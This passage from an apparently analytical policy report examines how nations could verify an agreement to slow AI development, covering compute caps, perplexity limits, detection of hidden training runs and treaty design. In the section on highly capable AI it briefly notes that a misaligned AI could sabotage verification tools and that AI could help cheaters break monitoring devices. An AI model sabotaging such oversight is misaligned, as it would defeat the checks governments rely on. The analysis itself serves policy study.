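| 10-fold | 6 months | 290 | Fewer than 1 |

The last row probably overstates the problem for small hidden runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more as runs get larger. According to Epoch AI, a modern transformer in the paper's experiments was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$.

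*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) also suggests slower erosion, based on small-scale tests. The tests combined public training methods and datasets from different years in runs of up to $10^{19}$ operations. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 1.9-fold a year. If data matters this much, banning only research into training algorithms would leave most of the erosion in place.

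A cap might even slow the erosion by keeping developers from the scale at which new methods help most. But the experiments behind this idea were tiny, and the results for frontier runs are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that AI capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

Copying a stronger model can suddenly cut the compute needed to reach similar abilities. DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Releasing a strong model could therefore put its abilities within reach of a much smaller secret project, even if nobody discovered a better way to train from scratch.

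The rate may also have changed this year. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined data on 13 OpenAI models for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training. On OpenAI's test, it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, in which case the faster fall would be temporary. Loss also falls when training runs get bigger, so these figures don't directly measure $g$. But negotiators who relied on the pre-2026 trend might lower a cap too slowly.

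### Progress without another large run

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results.

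*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests comparing developers' models and setting shared safety standards by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit wouldn't be loosened by better training methods, because it applies to the trained model. But inspectors would need access to a model to measure its perplexity, so the limit wouldn't help them find secret models.

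A loss limit would also miss everything a developer does after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much this later work adds, using 19 open-weight reasoning models. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models. A perplexity cap could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for closed models. The result might not hold if developers moved all their effort to reinforcement learning, which Lorica says a limit would encourage. Ivanov also points out that a developer could fake a bad score, since a model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

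### Would highly capable AI defeat verification?

Better AI would help inspectors search images, compare records and test models. It would also help a cheater disguise a site or break into a monitoring device. Suppose the chance of finding a hidden training run each month is proportional to the size of the run and to how good the tools are. If the tools get twice as good each year but the run shrinks threefold each year, a 10% monthly chance falls to 4.4% after two years. The chance of finding a run that lasts a year falls from 72% to 42%. The tools would have to improve threefold a year to keep these chances from falling.

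Scher and Thiergart discuss more powerful AI in an appendix to their 2024 report. They start from a common security benchmark, in which a state's strongest attack takes roughly 1,000 people several years and up to $1 billion. If AI becomes as good as human experts, they think a top-priority operation might involve 100,000 AI workers. Equipment built into chips would be especially vulnerable because it takes years to replace. AI might also break the cryptography that protects records, or find a way to make advanced chips outside the supply chain that inspectors watch.

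They think verification might still be possible, since AI could strengthen some checks and software is easier to update than chips. But they think trying to design robust verification tools for superintelligent AI today is probably futile, and that governments would need new ones. Governments might have to rely on AI to build those tools, and a misaligned system could sabotage them.

One of Scher and Thiergart's ideas is for countries to train their AI systems to refuse to help violate international agreements. A secret project would then have to rely on people or train a different system first. They think this is probably feasible for systems like those of 2024 after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for more advanced ones.

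Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about rules on data center computing, but they plan for rapid progress in training methods, which is a milder challenge than a superintelligent opponent. Their optimism therefore doesn't contradict Scher and Thiergart's warning.

### When the tools might be ready

Published forecasts mostly say how long the work would take once governments made it a priority:

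| Tool or rule | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their locations | Under a year | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 |
| Secure monitoring devices added to existing chips | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 |
| New chips with stronger security, in wide use | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 |
| Verified rules on data center computing | Within five years | Harack and colleagues, 2025 |
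| Verified rules on AI-enabled weapons | Limited even after five years | Harack and colleagues, 2025 |

Scher and Thiergart assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their estimates. No comparable effort has begun. In September 2026, Leicht and Singer still described the science of verification as "nascent" in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*. These forecasts provide little basis for choosing a calendar date, and none gives a probability that a government could use as $s$.

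If verification tools take five years to develop and the compute needed falls threefold a year, a run that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 120 by the time the tools were ready. Inspectors could still check declared chips, but finding 120 undeclared ones would be nearly hopeless. A government that expects the tools to take this long therefore has more reason to start tracking chips now.

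### Rushing, stalling and stockpiling

A deal to freeze development would preserve the lead that existed when it began, so the leader has a reason to widen that lead beforehand. Suppose an extra push lowers the leader's payoff by 10 but adds 50 if a freeze follows. The push is worthwhile if the chance of a freeze is above 20%. With the earlier values for $s$ and $w$, that chance is 6%, so the leader has no reason to rush. If successful tests raised $s$ to 0.8 and growing alarm raised $w$ to 0.4, the chance would be 32%, high enough to justify the push. Progress in verification could therefore speed up the race for a while.

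Something similar may have happened with nuclear testing. The United States and the Soviet Union finished large series of atmospheric tests before they agreed to the 1963 ban, and China carried out its last announced test two months before signing the 1996 treaty. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips to keep some unmonitored computing power. That would do more lasting damage than a burst of training, because the chips would still be hidden after the deal began. Governments could reduce the temptation by agreeing early that any future deal will cover every chip made after a date that has already passed.

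A laggard that expects to catch up has an incentive to delay, which it can do by questioning test results or asking for another trial. But if the gap is growing, a freeze might be the best result a laggard can hope for. In one of Scher and Thiergart's imagined futures, an American company automates nearly all remote work, and China, the laggard, threatens war unless it can verify that American development has slowed. China's present position is much less favorable to a deal, but Leicht and Singer think it may change as Chinese companies see more signs of danger in their own models.

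### Deals that change in stages

The two sides could sign a modest deal now and tighten it as verification tools improve. They might begin by declaring large training runs and counting chips, then add power sensors and network taps once those had survived hostile testing. They would accept a strict cap only when inspectors could check it. Nuclear agreements were also reached in stages, though an AI deal would have to move much faster. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the IAEA's statute dates from 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1970 and START from 1991.

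A staged deal has to settle what happens if the verification tools are late. If the limits tighten only once the tools are ready, a government that dislikes restraint has a reason to delay the tools. Pachocki's proposal reverses that incentive. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a plan for developers to adopt "common limits" and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a milestone. Delay would then hold back development, which gives developers a reason to finish the work. Pachocki was writing about companies, but states could use the same rule.

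The cap also needs a schedule. Suppose a treaty cuts it to a third of its level each year, but the compute needed for a given ability falls to a tenth. After two years, a run at the cap would be about 11 times as effective as the negotiators intended. A regular review could correct this, provided the old cap didn't stay in force whenever the parties disagreed. To avoid that, the treaty could have the cap keep falling at a cautious rate unless both governments voted to slow it.

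### Racing, signing or slowing alone

| Policy | Forecasts that favor it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Race until verification is ready | Tools arrive soon, AI stays controllable until then, and a secret lead would be decisive | The race produces a model that no later deal can contain |
| Sign a weak deal now | Tools arrive slowly, caps wear out quickly, and a small secret lead wouldn't decide much | The rival cheats, or refuses to tighten the deal later |
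| Slow alone while building tools | Tools arrive soon, the lead is large, and the country's own systems are dangerous | The lead runs out first |

Racing until verification is ready works only if the tools arrive before a catastrophically dangerous model does. Barnett notes that a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no one knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Once a dangerous model existed, tools designed to detect large training runs would lose much of their value.

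A weak deal makes more sense if good verification tools are many years away, since the parties could at least start counting chips while they are still concentrated in large sites. The deal should require little restraint at first, because the rival might be cheating. It is a poor choice for a government that thinks one hidden training run could be decisive, unless it lets that government keep developing AI in the meantime.

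A country that slows down alone, working at half speed for a year, loses about six months of its lead over a rival that continues at full speed. At that pace, a 12-month lead would last two years, perhaps long enough to fit monitoring devices to existing chips. Five years at half speed would use up 30 months, more than the 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes tighter chip controls could secure. Slowing down alone is therefore more plausible as a short pause to make particular systems safer than as a way to wait for a complete verification system.

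The same government can move between these policies as its forecasts change. But a government that is racing can always find another flaw in the verification tools and put off a deal indefinitely. It could guard against this by deciding beforehand what test would show that the tools are ready, such as a joint trial in which inspectors must catch an agreed share of hidden training runs without exceeding an agreed number of false alarms.
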